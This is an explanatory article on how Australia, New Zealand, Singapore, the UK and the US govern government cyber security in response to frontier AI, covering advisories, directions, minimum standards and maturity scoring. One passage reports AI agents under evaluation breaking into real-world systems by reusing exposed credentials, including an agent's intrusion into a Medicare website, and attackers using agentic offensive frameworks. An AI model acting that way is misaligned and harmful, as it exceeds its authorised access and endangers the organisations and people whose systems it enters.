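# Government cyber security governance for frontier AI: minimum standards, executive accountability and assurance

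## Frontier AI and the bodies that set government cyber security rules

Government cyber security governance is the system of rules, offices and checks a state uses to protect its own computers and the information on them. It determines who writes the security rules for departments, who is accountable for following them, and how people outside a department find out whether it has complied. In 2026 frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models available at a given time, became one of its main concerns because the newest models had become good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. National cyber agencies, which give technical security advice and often set standards, published a series of notices telling departments and companies to prepare. The agencies wrote few new rules. They mostly pointed government bodies to existing ones and asked them to confirm which executives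 were accountable for the risk.

New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Cyber readiness in the Frontier AI era* (2026), defined frontier AI as the most advanced, cutting-edge models available. It took its text largely from Australia, and the Australian Government's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* (2026) has the same definition. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) uses the term for "the most recent advanced AI models". None of the three definitions sets a threshold, such as an amount of computing power or a test score, so a model drops out of the category once better ones overtake it. This would be a serious gap in a law that regulated AI developers, but it matters less in government cyber security rules, because the duties fall on government bodies and their systems, whichever model an attacker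 uses.

### Three kinds of AI-related cyber risk

Frontier AI can increase a government body's cyber risk when attackers use it, when the body itself runs it, or when an AI agent breaks into a system without its developer intending it to.

Attackers' use of AI drew most of the attention in 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), or ASD, which is both an intelligence service and Australia's cyber agency, explained why on 9 April. Software has always contained vulnerabilities, flaws that let an outsider make a program do things its owner does not want. Finding a serious one and building a working exploit for it used to take rare expertise and a lot of time, so many flaws went unnoticed for years. Both requirements fall as models get better at reading code and reasoning about it. ASD cited the AI company Anthropic, whose Claude Mythos model had found flaws that survived decades of human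 review and millions of automated tests. A software maker who runs such a model first can repair the flaws before anyone exploits them. The danger is that attackers will exploit a flaw after it is discovered but before it is repaired. According to Singapore's agency, frontier models can reportedly cut the time needed to find a flaw and engineer an exploit from months to hours.

The attacks took longer to appear than the warnings. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several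 sectors described attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", which are software for running intrusions with AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little human supervision). Developers had intended the frameworks for red teaming, in which an organisation has its own systems attacked as a test. The UK agency added that none of the weaknesses involved was new. Attackers also do not need a frontier model for this work. The agency attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to the frameworks' wide availability, together with cheap open models and illegal resale of access to other models.

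A government body's own use of AI creates risk even without an attacker. Staff may paste sensitive files into a chatbot run by an outside company, and that company may suffer a breach or answer to a foreign government. Australia's Department of Home Affairs addressed part of this risk in October 2025, before the frontier AI notices began, when it issued advice on using generative AI with OFFICIAL information, the marking for routine government business (Australian Government, *Protective Security Policy Advisories under the PSPF*). In guidance of 5 August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) listed dependence on AI providers separately from AI-enabled attacks, and included supply chains and foreign ownership, control and influence among the things to assess. Buying AI to defend against such attacks combines the two risks. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics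 before buying into frontier AI* reports that ASD encourages these purchases in the medium term but warns that a poorly implemented system can add to the danger.

An unintended intrusion starts with a developer who is running or testing an agent for some other purpose. Martin reported in September that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026. In most cases the models got in by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials. This can look exactly like a criminal break-in to the affected organisation, which sees an unknown party log in with a password that should not have worked. The aftermath differs because there is an identifiable company, which may hold records of what its agent did, and no hostile motive to uncover. Rules about a department's own use of AI do not cover an agent that somebody else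 operates, so the department's ordinary access controls have to stop it.

### From policy to control

A control is a specific safeguard, such as multi-factor authentication (MFA). MFA requires users to give a second proof of identity besides their password when they log in, such as a code from a phone or a physical key, so that a stolen password is not enough. New Zealand's system shows how a general policy leads to a rule like this being applied to a particular login screen.

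The top level is a protective security framework, a government's policy for its own security, which covers governance, people, information and buildings. Policy at this level is too general to specify how people log in. New Zealand's framework, the Protective Security Requirements (PSR), requires every public service department to have a cyber security framework. NCSC New Zealand publishes its own as a model, with five functions that run from governance through prevention and detection to recovery, and MFA is part of prevention.

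The New Zealand Information Security Manual (NZISM) lists detailed technical controls for the people who build and run systems. Few executives will read it, and a department that tries to implement all of it at once may be late with the important controls. The NCSC has therefore drawn up ten Minimum Cyber Security Standards and tells departments to start their action plans with them. A minimum standard is the lowest level of a set of controls that a government body is expected to reach. The standard on multi-factor authentication (MFA), for example, calls for organisations to adopt MFA to help protect business-critical and external-facing systems from unauthorised access, misuse or compromise.

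To apply that requirement, the department still has to decide which systems are business-critical and find every way of logging in to them. Singapore's advisory is more detailed. It calls for MFA on all administrative interfaces, gateways and cloud management consoles, and where a system cannot support MFA, for a list of approved internet addresses from which people may connect. If the payroll runs on a legacy system, meaning technology so old or unsupported that it is hard to secure, and that system cannot handle a second factor, the department can replace it, isolate it or leave it alone. Each option leaves some residual risk, which a named person has to accept or refuse.

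The last link is assurance, which covers both the evidence that the control exists and works and the process of gathering it. For MFA, the evidence might be an inventory of external systems and their login settings, or the result of a test that tries to get in with a password alone. A department can report in good faith that it has adopted MFA while a forgotten supplier account still needs only a password. Good assurance finds that account, but a self-assessment, in which the body rates its own compliance, may well miss it.

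Other countries arrange the links in much the same order under different names. In Australia, the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF) sits above ASD's Information Security Manual and a shorter baseline called the Essential Eight. ASD grades the Essential Eight by maturity level, a score for how fully and consistently a body has put a control in place. According to the Government Cyber Unit's *Cyber security in government*, British government bodies work under a functional standard for security, GovS 007, and a Cyber Security Standard that prescribes the assurance process.

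An advisory explains how to apply existing policy to a new matter, while a direction is an order that government bodies must carry out. The Australian Government describes its policy advisories as guidance products that help bodies implement the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), although iTnews called the frontier AI advisory mandatory. The binding requirements come from the PSPF itself and from the directions that the Secretary of Home Affairs can issue under it.

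### Who does what in each country

The table gives the division of work at the end of 2026.

| Country | Security policy for government bodies | Technical standards and advice | Central direction and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Department of Home Affairs, through the PSPF | ASD | Home Affairs issues directions and collects annual self-assessments |
| New Zealand | New Zealand Security Intelligence Service, through the PSR | NCSC, part of the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB) | Government Chief Information Security Officer, a role within the GCSB |
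| United Kingdom | Government Cyber Unit for cyber security; Cabinet Office for wider government security | NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ | Government Cyber Unit, through the GovAssure process |
| United States | Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for standards; Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for operational advice | CISA issues binding directives; OMB oversees agencies |

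In Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the cyber agency is part of the signals intelligence service. The head of New Zealand's NCSC, Catriona Robinson, is also a deputy director-general of the country's signals intelligence service, the GCSB, according to NCSC New Zealand's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026). The United States splits the work between a civilian agency, CISA, and an intelligence agency, the National Security Agency. *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), issued by the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, has two signatories from the United States, one from each agency, and one each from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

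New Zealand's Government Chief Information Security Officer (GCISO) leads on information security across the public service. The NCSC requires "GCISO-mandated agencies" to implement the minimum standards and invites everyone else to do so voluntarily.

American law separates policy, standards and operations more sharply. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, OMB, part of the president's executive office, sets and oversees security policy for federal agencies. NIST, a scientific body in the Department of Commerce, writes the standards and the catalogue of controls. CISA, in the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies carry out the policy and can order them to fix particular weaknesses by a set date. Military and intelligence systems follow separate rules.

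British responsibilities for government cyber security have moved twice in little more than a year. In June 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, transferred government and public sector cyber security from the Cabinet Office to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), to integrate it into the Government Digital Service (Starmer, 2025, *Machinery of Government*). On 6 January 2026 DSIT launched the plan summarised in the Government Cyber Unit's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026). Ministers told the UK Parliament that day that the plan was backed by more than £210 million and that the Unit would hold departments to account for their cyber security. The trade body ADS noted that the Unit would work closely with the Government Security Group, which had stayed in the Cabinet Office.

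In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT. The Government Digital Service went to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), while public sector AI adoption and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, went to the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) sets out these transfers without mentioning government cyber security by name. SC Media UK's *How The UK's Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity* places cyber security in DCMS with the Digital Service. The Record's *Andy Burnham signals continuity on UK cyber policy* (2026) reported that the cyber security minister, Liz Lloyd, also received a post there, and DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026) confirms that the cyber security team for the wider economy has moved to DCMS. The Government Cyber Unit is very probably in DCMS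 now too, although its web page, which predates the change, still names DSIT.

As a result, the office urging departments to adopt AI and the office responsible for their cyber security answer to different ministers. Grace Carter of the software company Elastic asked in SC Media UK whether AI and cyber policy could stay coordinated under that arrangement. Jake Taylor of the security firm Filigran saw the sense in keeping cyber security with the Digital Service, but thought the move might add complexity.

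The British centre, wherever it sits in government, has limited power over the roughly 465 bodies it oversees, each with its own leaders, budget and systems. In a talk reported in *UK Government Shifts to Service-Led Cyber Governance After Audit* (Poireault, 2026), Breandán Knowlton-Hung, the civil service's deputy chief information security officer, said the centre sets direction and monitors the overall risk, while departments own and manage their local risks. "A mandate is permission to direct," he said. "It isn't the ability to make change happen." The government now plans to reserve hard central authority for a few risks that could harm everyone, and otherwise to offer services that departments want to use. One such service scans thousands of public organisations for weaknesses visible from outside and notifies whoever can fix them. Knowlton-Hung said it had cut the median time to fix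 one class of internet domain flaw from about 50 days to eight.

### The publications of 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published its first guidance two days later, according to the directorate's 30 April update. On 15 April Singapore's agency issued its advisory, and two British ministers wrote an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) followed on 23 April. Home Affairs had released the Australian advisory by 1 June, when GovTech Review published *Getting the basics right* (2026), and New Zealand's adaptation came out on 4 June. The Five Eyes agencies issued a joint statement on 22 June. On 1 December the UK's NCSC issued a further warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability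 demands a response* (2026).

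## How frontier AI advisories attach to existing security policy

Australia's Department of Home Affairs published *PSPF Policy Advisory 001-2026* (2026) seven weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. KBI.Media's *Securing Identities, Privileges, And Access Paths Will Enable AI To Operate* (2026) gives the date as 26 May. New Zealand's NCSC released its adaptation nine days later. Both advisories argue that frontier AI makes old weaknesses more dangerous, so government bodies should promptly follow the rules they already have for dealing with them. Neither advisory adds any controls, so its force depends on the rules it cites.

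### The case for following existing rules

The Department of Home Affairs wrote its *Policy Advisory* (2026) for the heads of government bodies, their security chiefs, procurement officers and other staff, according to Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks*. The advisory says government faces a "vulnerability storm", in which frontier AI increases the risk from known vulnerabilities, legacy systems and weak cyber hygiene (the routine upkeep of systems), and speeds up the consequences. iTnews described the storm differently, as a mass of newly discovered flaws arriving faster than anyone can patch them.

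The two descriptions call for different remedies. A department that has put off known repairs can catch up by doing what its rules already require. A department that is up to date but then receives several times as many patches needs more staff or automation, which compliance checks won't provide. Home Affairs' wording mostly fits the department that is behind.

Both governments then state that their bodies can stay protected without access to the most advanced models. A department can therefore start work without waiting to buy anything. The statement concerns only the most advanced models, not AI in general. In the same month, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) recommended using AI to strengthen existing practices, though not to replace them. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's later *Rapid Review into Australian Government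 arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* went a little further, finding that the fundamentals remain essential but that agencies should make greater use of AI in defence.

Four priorities follow, nearly identical in the two countries.

Government bodies should start by complying with existing policy, which in Australia means the PSPF, the Information Security Manual and the Essential Eight. NCSC New Zealand substituted the PSR, the NZISM, its own Cyber Security Framework and the ten minimum standards. It told agencies to "review and assure" their compliance. "Assure" implies gathering evidence, but the NCSC did not specify how much evidence is enough or who should receive it.

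Bodies should also confirm that an executive is accountable for managing the cyber risk from frontier AI. This does not create a new position. Where a chief executive is already accountable for security, recording the confirmation in meeting minutes might be enough.

The priority on guidance is the least demanding. Australian bodies are to engage with material from ASD and Home Affairs, and New Zealand agencies are to review the NCSC's material on frontier AI. This approach does let the cyber agencies update their technical advice without reissuing the advisory.

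Of the four priorities, only the last, to find and fix material gaps that attackers using AI could exploit, necessarily leads to changes in a computer system. New Zealand's text does not define "material", so each agency decides whether, for example, an unsupported payroll server behind a firewall counts. The NCSC called all four priorities immediate but gave no dates.

New Zealand's advisory differs from Australia's in more than the names of the rulebooks. New Zealand's cyber agency, the NCSC, issued its advisory, whereas in Australia the policy department, Home Affairs, issued the advisory and ASD supplied an annex. Home Affairs highlighted PSPF requirements on subjects including internet-facing systems, procurement and supply chains, gateways, patching and legacy technology. The NCSC instead set out its five-function framework and the ten standards. Under the framework, agencies should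 know how security responsibilities are divided between them and their suppliers, but none of the ten standards deals with suppliers. Agencies that follow the advisory's priority on guidance will find more about suppliers in the NCSC's April guidance, which advises organisations to review how their suppliers manage vulnerabilities, including whether those suppliers use AI to find them.

### Six steps and the controls behind them

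ASD's annex gives practical advice in six steps, under the instruction to "lock down the fundamentals now". New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre reissued the steps in *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI*, which breaks them into 15 actions and lists the numbers of the existing controls that correspond to each action.

| Step | Horizon | Main actions | Existing controls listed |
|---|---|---|---|
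| Secure | Short term | Apply approved configurations, remove unneeded services, correct settings that drift | 9 |
| Reduce | Short term | Look for vulnerabilities continuously, patch according to risk | 4 |
| Replace | Short term | Manage legacy systems, then replace or isolate them | 1 |
| Prepare | Medium term | Review and rehearse plans for incidents and recovery | 3 |
| Adopt | Medium term | Use AI to check software, assess systems and monitor them | 0 |
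| Modernise | Longer term | Design systems that limit access, protect data and give visibility | 28 |

iTnews called the Australian original a maturity model. New Zealand's version has no levels and no score, so it works more like a schedule, in which a department deals with configuration, patching and old technology before it turns to AI.

Four of the 15 actions in the table have no matching control in existing policy. One is detecting and correcting configuration drift, the gradual movement of a system's settings away from the approved ones. The other three make up the entire "Adopt" step, so an agency that never uses AI for defence will not breach any of the listed controls, even though its own cyber agency recommends doing so. A single control for legacy systems has to cover both managing the risk and replacing the technology, which for many departments will be the most expensive item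 in the table.

The sheet also appears to contain a copying error. The intended outcome under "Prepare" repeats the secure configuration text from "Secure", although the actions below it concern incident planning.

In July, the Australian Signals Directorate gave more specific advice in *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, written for government, critical infrastructure and large enterprises. Its medium-term suggestions include moving internet-facing services to cloud providers that take responsibility for fixing vulnerabilities quickly, and preferring suppliers that ship security patches separately from optional new features. Separate patches let customers turn on automatic patching with less fear of breaking something. An organisation could use both suggestions as purchasing criteria more easily than it could use an instruction to comply with the Information Security Manual.

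### Which parts are binding

Most of the apparent contradiction in the Australian advisory's legal status comes from confusing the advisory with the requirements it cites. The Australian Government classes the advisory as guidance, but iTnews called it mandatory, and Home Affairs itself wrote that government bodies "must ensure" they have appropriate protection.

Those requirements come from the PSPF, which is government policy, not an act of parliament. The law firm Mallesons says in *The Protective Security Policy Framework has been updated* (2025) that compliance is mandatory for non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which include most departments and agencies. Australian Government Architecture's *Protective security policy framework* links that category to the Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act. The Act requires the head of such an entity to govern it in a way that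 is not inconsistent with government policy, which gives the PSPF some legal backing. Corporate Commonwealth entities, which have their own legal identity, need only treat the PSPF as better practice.

The framework also applies to other organisations in certain cases. A cloud host or recruitment firm has to apply PSPF controls when its government contract requires them, and a state agency has to apply them when it holds material the Commonwealth has classified. Legislation can also require PSPF controls. An explanatory statement on the Federal Register of Legislation (2025) describes amendments that add certain PSPF controls to an accreditation scheme, so that the latest release applies to that scheme.

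iTnews reports that the PSPF requires Maturity Level Two of the Essential Eight for patching applications. A department below that level was breaking the PSPF both before and after 26 May, whether or not anyone there had read the advisory. If another department meets every PSPF requirement but ignores the advice to engage with frontier AI guidance, it does not appear to have broken any rule. "Mandatory" is therefore accurate for the rules that Home Affairs cited, but not for the advisory itself.

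The Department of Home Affairs' earlier *Policy Advisory* on generative AI and OFFICIAL information, from October 2025, fits this division less neatly. It also relies on existing PSPF responsibilities, but adds that government bodies must give access only to products from OpenAI, Anthropic or certified hosts, or to products that have been checked for foreign ownership, control or influence. That reads like a new condition. A department that ignored it might not breach a numbered requirement, but would have trouble persuading an auditor that it had assessed the risk properly. An advisory can gain practical force this way when it is specific enough to compare with what a department did, but the frontier AI advisory is mostly not that specific.

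Similarly, in New Zealand the minimum standards bind the agencies covered by the GCISO's mandate, while the NCSC describes the advisory as official advice.

### Releases, directions and American directives

Home Affairs can make a new measure binding by including it in the annual PSPF release or in a direction. The nearest American equivalent to a direction is a binding operational directive, which CISA issues to civilian agencies.

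| Instrument | Issuer | Who must follow it | Timing | If a body does not comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPF advisory | Home Affairs | Nobody, except where it repeats a PSPF requirement | No fixed date | No consequence beyond that of the requirement |
| Annual PSPF release | Home Affairs | Non-corporate Commonwealth entities | Yearly | The body reports the shortfall to its minister and Home Affairs |
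| PSPF direction | Secretary of Home Affairs | Heads of those entities | Any time, and it can set its own deadline | The body reports the failure in its PSPF reporting |
| US binding operational directive | Department of Homeland Security, through CISA | Federal civilian agencies | Any time, with dates in the directive | CISA reports to OMB, which can restrict technology spending |

The annual release is slow because Home Affairs consults before it changes anything. According to the Department of Home Affairs' *PSPF Annual Release* (2026), the department reviews the policy each year, works through a Government Security Committee and publishes a list of mandatory requirements showing how bodies must report on each. The department's *PSPF Guidelines 2026* (2026) describes the guidelines that accompany the release as optional, and bodies do not have to report whether they follow them.

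Release 2026 came out on 1 July, five weeks after the advisory, and was the first chance to make a frontier AI measure permanent. The main changes listed in the Department of Home Affairs' *PSPF Release 2026 now available* (2026) include planning for encryption that can withstand quantum computers, duties for staff who use their own devices, and training on AI use, which is the only listed change that mentions AI. Five weeks was probably too little time for the committees involved to do more.

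Directions are quicker. The Secretary of Home Affairs takes advice from the government's technical agencies and then orders the heads of government bodies to deal with a particular risk. The Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* lists nine issued between April 2023 and February 2026. Several restrict products or require their removal, including TikTok, DeepSeek and Kaspersky software. The February 2026 direction required bodies to find their Cisco SD-WAN systems, which connect an organisation's offices over a wide area, then update them and report any sign of compromise.

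The deadlines can be short. Cyber Daily's *Home Affairs updates Protective Security Policy Framework* reported that bodies had until 31 October 2025 to remove everything on the government's Deny List. Home Affairs had published that direction on 22 October, nine days earlier. A direction can also lead to a permanent rule. In October 2025 the Secretary ordered bodies to stop staff from revealing online that they held security clearances, and Release 2026 then strengthened those restrictions.

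Home Affairs issued five directions in the 2024–25 financial year, and all bodies reported full compliance with every one, according to IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift*. These results need some caution because they are self-reported. Full compliance is easy to believe for a ban on one app, which a department can block and then search for. But one of the five directions required bodies to take stock of their technology and actively manage the risks from vulnerable items. In September 2026, Home Affairs ordered another stocktake, this time of legacy systems.

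American directives can last longer and cover more. The law defines them as compulsory directions to protect federal systems from a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or risk, and it exempts national security systems. Under Binding Operational Directive 22-01, issued in November 2021, CISA kept a catalogue of flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and agencies had to fix each one by its listed date, normally within two weeks for recent flaws. Each new entry set a deadline without a new directive, which suits a period when new flaws appear quickly. Australia's Deny List works similarly, but for products that government bodies may not use. The Australian directions up to February 2026 include no equivalent for flaws in products that those bodies may keep.

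None of these instruments leads to a fine. The Australian Signals Directorate's (2026) report to Parliament on government cyber security notes that Australia's non-corporate entities must report their security posture to their minister and to Home Affairs. The pressure to comply comes from having to admit a failure to people who control careers and budgets. The American sanction is formally stronger because OMB can withhold technology funding, but doing so may leave an agency with weak systems less able to repair them.

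### What reuse saves and what it leaves out

Reusing existing rules saves time and avoids duplicate work. Home Affairs could publish within weeks because it did not have to negotiate new requirements, and New Zealand could adapt the text in days because every country in its position has a manual and a baseline to insert. Departments can use the inventories, reports and staff they already have. A separate set of frontier AI controls would probably have repeated most of the old ones, and security teams would have had to prove the same patching twice.

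Citing existing rules instead of copying them also helps an advisory stay current when those rules change. *ASD evolves Essential Eight, introduces new Essentials series* (Gliddon, 2026) reported on 23 June that ASD was introducing a broader set of guidance alongside the Essential Eight, less than a month after Home Affairs had told bodies to comply with the Essential Eight. An advisory that had copied the old controls would have started to go out of date almost immediately.

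Reusing existing policy cannot change the position of a department that was already behind. Such a department knew in April that its patches were late, and in May it learned that the delay had become more dangerous. That may have helped its security chief win an argument for funding, but the advisory brought no money and set no deadline. The Queenslander's *AI breach prompts leaders to hit refresh on old tech* (2026) reports that the May budget separately set aside $160 million for cyber security at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare payments. A department that already complied could satisfy the compliance priority without changing anything, even though ASD was warning that the time between the discovery and the exploitation of a flaw had fallen from days to hours.

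The Department of Home Affairs used its stronger power four months after the May advice, which had already identified legacy systems as part of the problem. After a publicised intrusion into a Medicare website by an OpenAI agent, the department issued Direction 002-2026, which requires bodies to reduce the risks from vulnerable legacy technology. Bodies have six months to complete a stocktake of their legacy systems, according to iTnews' *Home Affairs orders gov-wide 'legacy' system stocktake within six months*.

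By contrast, Singapore's advisory of 15 April addresses organisations in general and starts with technical measures, without referring them to a rulebook. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore lists six immediate measures: fixing serious flaws, turning on MFA, securing development systems, tightening cloud settings, removing unnecessary access, and protecting against denial-of-service attacks. Some include a decision rule. For example, organisations should find every development and test system reachable from the internet, put strict access controls on it, and immediately disconnect any system they cannot restrict in this way.

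In the longer term, Singapore's agency wants organisations to treat serious vulnerabilities as urgent security incidents rather than routine maintenance, test patches in isolated environments first, and detect stolen credentials within minutes. It also recommends AI-assisted scanning for flaws and weak settings, arguing that these tools can match the speed of AI-powered attacks. This conflicts with Australia's advice less than it seems to, because the agency does not insist on frontier models and ASD recommends AI for similar work in the medium term.

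Few of the measures in Singapore's advisory were new in 2026. The advisory sets no calendar deadlines, requires no reporting and makes no executive accountable, so an organisation can ignore it without having to explain why. It still helps a technician get started more than the Australian and New Zealand advisories do, because it names the systems to look for. Those two are more useful to a minister or auditor, who can ask a department for the compliance reports it already has to submit.

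The clearest practical difference is in login security. Singapore lists multi-factor authentication (MFA) among its immediate measures. New Zealand includes it in the ten minimum standards, but the advisory's accompanying action sheet does not mention it. The nearest action, designing systems to enforce authorised access, is in the longer-term step. ASD later gave the subject more prominence by including a separate entry for identity and access management in a similar list for company boards, published in August with the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD).

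## What the minimum standards require and how they are scored

In its June advisory, New Zealand told agencies to start with the ten Minimum Cyber Security Standards, which were then seven months old. Australia and the United Kingdom also have minimum standards, but the three governments test for different things, so the same department could pass one test and fail another. Most of New Zealand's requirements concern whether an agency has a working process. Australia's Essential Eight specifies technical settings and time limits. Under the UK's Cyber Assessment Framework, assessors judge whether a department has achieved a result.

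### New Zealand's ten standards

The standards took effect on 30 October 2025 and bind the agencies under the GCISO's mandate. The NCSC's *Minimum Cyber Security Standards* (2025) defines these as the agencies set out in the Protective Security Requirements. These agencies must meet a minimum level and be able to report on it. The NCSC chose the standards' ten subjects after considering the most likely routes of attack, real incidents and agencies' views, according to its *Minimum Cyber Security Standards Guidance* (2025).

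Each standard has four maturity levels: informal, planned and tracked, standardised, and quantitatively controlled. The minimum is Level 2 (planned and tracked), which requires the right policies and controls to be in place and repeatable, at least in the most important business units.

| Standard | Main requirements at Level 2 |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Adopt a cyber risk framework, define how much risk is tolerable, and review changes in the threats |
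| Security awareness | Train new staff on approved systems, passwords, threats and policies, and keep the training up to date |
| Assets and their importance | Keep a basic inventory of hardware, software and data, and classify critical and externally facing systems |
| Secure configuration of software | Write baseline security settings and apply them to all new systems |
| Patching | Decide which patches come first, approve them through a set process, and be able to undo a patch that fails |
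| Multi-factor authentication | Use MFA for business-critical and externally facing systems, third-party services and administrators |
| Detect unusual behaviour | Collect logs from those systems centrally and check them for signs such as repeated failed logins |
| Least privilege | Grant, review and remove access through a formal process, and monitor administrators' activity |
| Data recovery | Back up critical systems and test recovery |
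| Response planning | Write incident plans, update them after incidents, and assign roles to employees |

Level 2 is a modest target, and some of its wording is open to interpretation. For example, agencies should limit administrator rights on workstations "where possible", and the process for granting access can pass if staff have "largely complied with" it.

Several safeguards relevant to the frontier AI advisory's concerns appear only at Level 3. At Level 2, the minimum, an agency must apply secure settings to new systems but does not have to review its legacy platforms against them. The response planning standard calls for a process to develop and test plans, yet Level 2 requires no tests. Risks at Level 2 may also have "non-specific or departmental owners", which fits poorly with the advisory's request that agencies confirm executive accountability. The maturity criteria mention AI only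 once, at Level 4, as a way to analyse logs.

The standards cover business-critical systems, which an organisation needs for normal operations, and externally facing systems. The NCSC counts a system as externally facing only if it lies outside the organisation's authorisation boundary and is either business-critical or connected to a business-critical system. An old campaign website with no link to a business-critical system therefore falls outside the standards, even though anyone on the internet can reach it.

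### How New Zealand agencies score themselves

Agencies complete the assessment in a spreadsheet that they also use for their wider protective security report. The NCSC's *Cyber Security Capability Maturity Model (CS-CMM)* (2025) suggests starting with the standard on assets, because an agency cannot tell whether its critical systems have multi-factor authentication until it knows which systems are critical. Staff then gather evidence, such as a policy, a recent audit or a statement from an in-house expert, and choose one of three answers for each question.

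"Yes" means that all the conditions are in place, and "no" means that none are. "Partial" means either that the agency has met some of the conditions or that it is not meeting them but plans future work. An agency with MFA on nine of its ten critical systems would answer "partial", but an agency with MFA on none of them and a project planned for next year could give the same answer. Agencies can explain which meaning applies in an optional comment box.

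The spreadsheet turns the answers into a radar diagram showing the maturity level for each standard. The guidance has no formula for combining the ten levels into one, and the results do not affect the agency's score under the Protective Security Requirements.

The first reporting period ran from 1 November 2025 to 30 April 2026. It closed about three weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and five weeks before the June advisory, so the first results mostly describe agencies before frontier AI became a government priority. From November 2026 the NCSC is moving the standards to the calendar-year period that agencies already use for protective security.

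The NCSC said it would use the first round of results to decide whether to raise the minimum above Level 2, and whether some standards should have a higher minimum than others. In the meantime, it suggests that agencies work towards Level 3, which covers the whole organisation. It also expects each agency to assess whether its risks call for more than the minimum.

### The Essential Eight at Maturity Level Two

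New Zealand grades how well organised an agency is, while ASD's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017), last updated in November 2023, grades the kind of attacker an organisation can withstand. Level 2 in New Zealand is therefore not equivalent to Level Two in Australia. An Australian organisation at Level Zero has not reached Level One, which addresses attackers who use widely available tools against any victim they can find. Level Two addresses attackers who choose targets more carefully, put effort into phishing and try to get around weak MFA. Level Three addresses attackers who rely much less on public tools and exploit the particular weaknesses of their target.

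*What are the requirements for Essential Eight Maturity Level 2?*, a page by an Australian technology supplier, describes Level Two as the mandatory minimum for Commonwealth entities. The table gives examples of its requirements, some of which already apply at Level One.

| Strategy | Examples of requirements at Level Two |
|---|---|
| Patch applications | Scan online services daily for missing patches, and fix critical flaws in them within 48 hours |
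| Patch operating systems | Meet the same limit for internet-facing servers, and replace systems that suppliers no longer support |
| Multi-factor authentication | Use phishing-resistant MFA for all users, including when they log in to a workstation |
| Restrict administrative privileges | Check requests for privileged access, and give administrators separate accounts for that work |
| Application control | Let only approved programs run, apply Microsoft's recommended blocklist, and review the rules every year |
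| Restrict Microsoft Office macros | Disable macros, the small programs inside documents, for staff who have no business need for them |
| User application hardening | Apply both ASD's and the supplier's security settings, following the stricter where they conflict |
| Regular backups | Back up data and settings, and practise restoring them to a common point in time |

This list is much more specific than New Zealand's, for example in specifying phishing-resistant MFA. A physical security key can qualify because it responds only to the genuine site, but a code sent by text message does not, because an attacker can trick someone into typing it into a fake login page. New Zealand's standard does not require phishing resistance at any level. Its explanatory text allows the credentials to be "of the same factor or type", which, read literally, would let two passwords count as MFA. ASD rules that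 out even at Level One by requiring something the user physically has.

ASD tells organisations to reach the same level across all eight strategies before they move to a higher one. It does not set this out as a formula, but the usual reading is that the weakest strategy determines the overall result, as the software company ManageEngine explains in *What is ASD Essential Eight Maturity Model compliance?*. If m1 to m8 are the levels for the eight strategies, overall maturity is:

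M = min(m1, ..., m8)

If a department has reached Level Two in seven strategies but only Level One in application control, its overall maturity is min(2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 2) = 1. The average would be 1.875, which looks almost compliant. Using the minimum prevents a department from offsetting weak application control with very good backups, since attackers look for weaknesses.

Because the overall score is the lowest of the eight strategy scores, a department at Level Three in seven strategies and Level One in the eighth scores the same overall as a department at Level One in everything. ManageEngine notes that organisations have to spend on whichever strategies lag behind, usually application control or macro settings. That spending may not reduce risk the most. A department with few macros and hundreds of internet-facing servers might gain more from patching faster than the rules require,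 but this would not raise its score.

An organisation that cannot apply a requirement to a system can document an exception, have it approved and add a compensating control, such as isolating the system. ASD says that appropriate exceptions should not stop an organisation from being assessed as meeting a level. A department with forty exceptions can therefore report the same Level Two as a department with none, and the score alone will not show the difference.

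### Outcomes and profiles in the United Kingdom

The UK's NCSC publishes the Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF), which groups around 40 "contributing outcomes" under four objectives: managing security risk, protecting against attack, detecting security events and limiting the impact of incidents. The CAF has no maturity levels. Version 4.0, from August 2025, added material on understanding attackers, developing software securely and AI-related risks.

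For each outcome, the CAF lists indicators of good practice under the headings "achieved" and "not achieved", and for many outcomes also "partially achieved". An assessor normally needs to see every indicator under "achieved" before giving that result, and a single indicator under "not achieved" is normally enough for a result of "not achieved". But the NCSC presents the indicators as an aid to expert judgement, so an assessor can accept a different safeguard that achieves the same thing.

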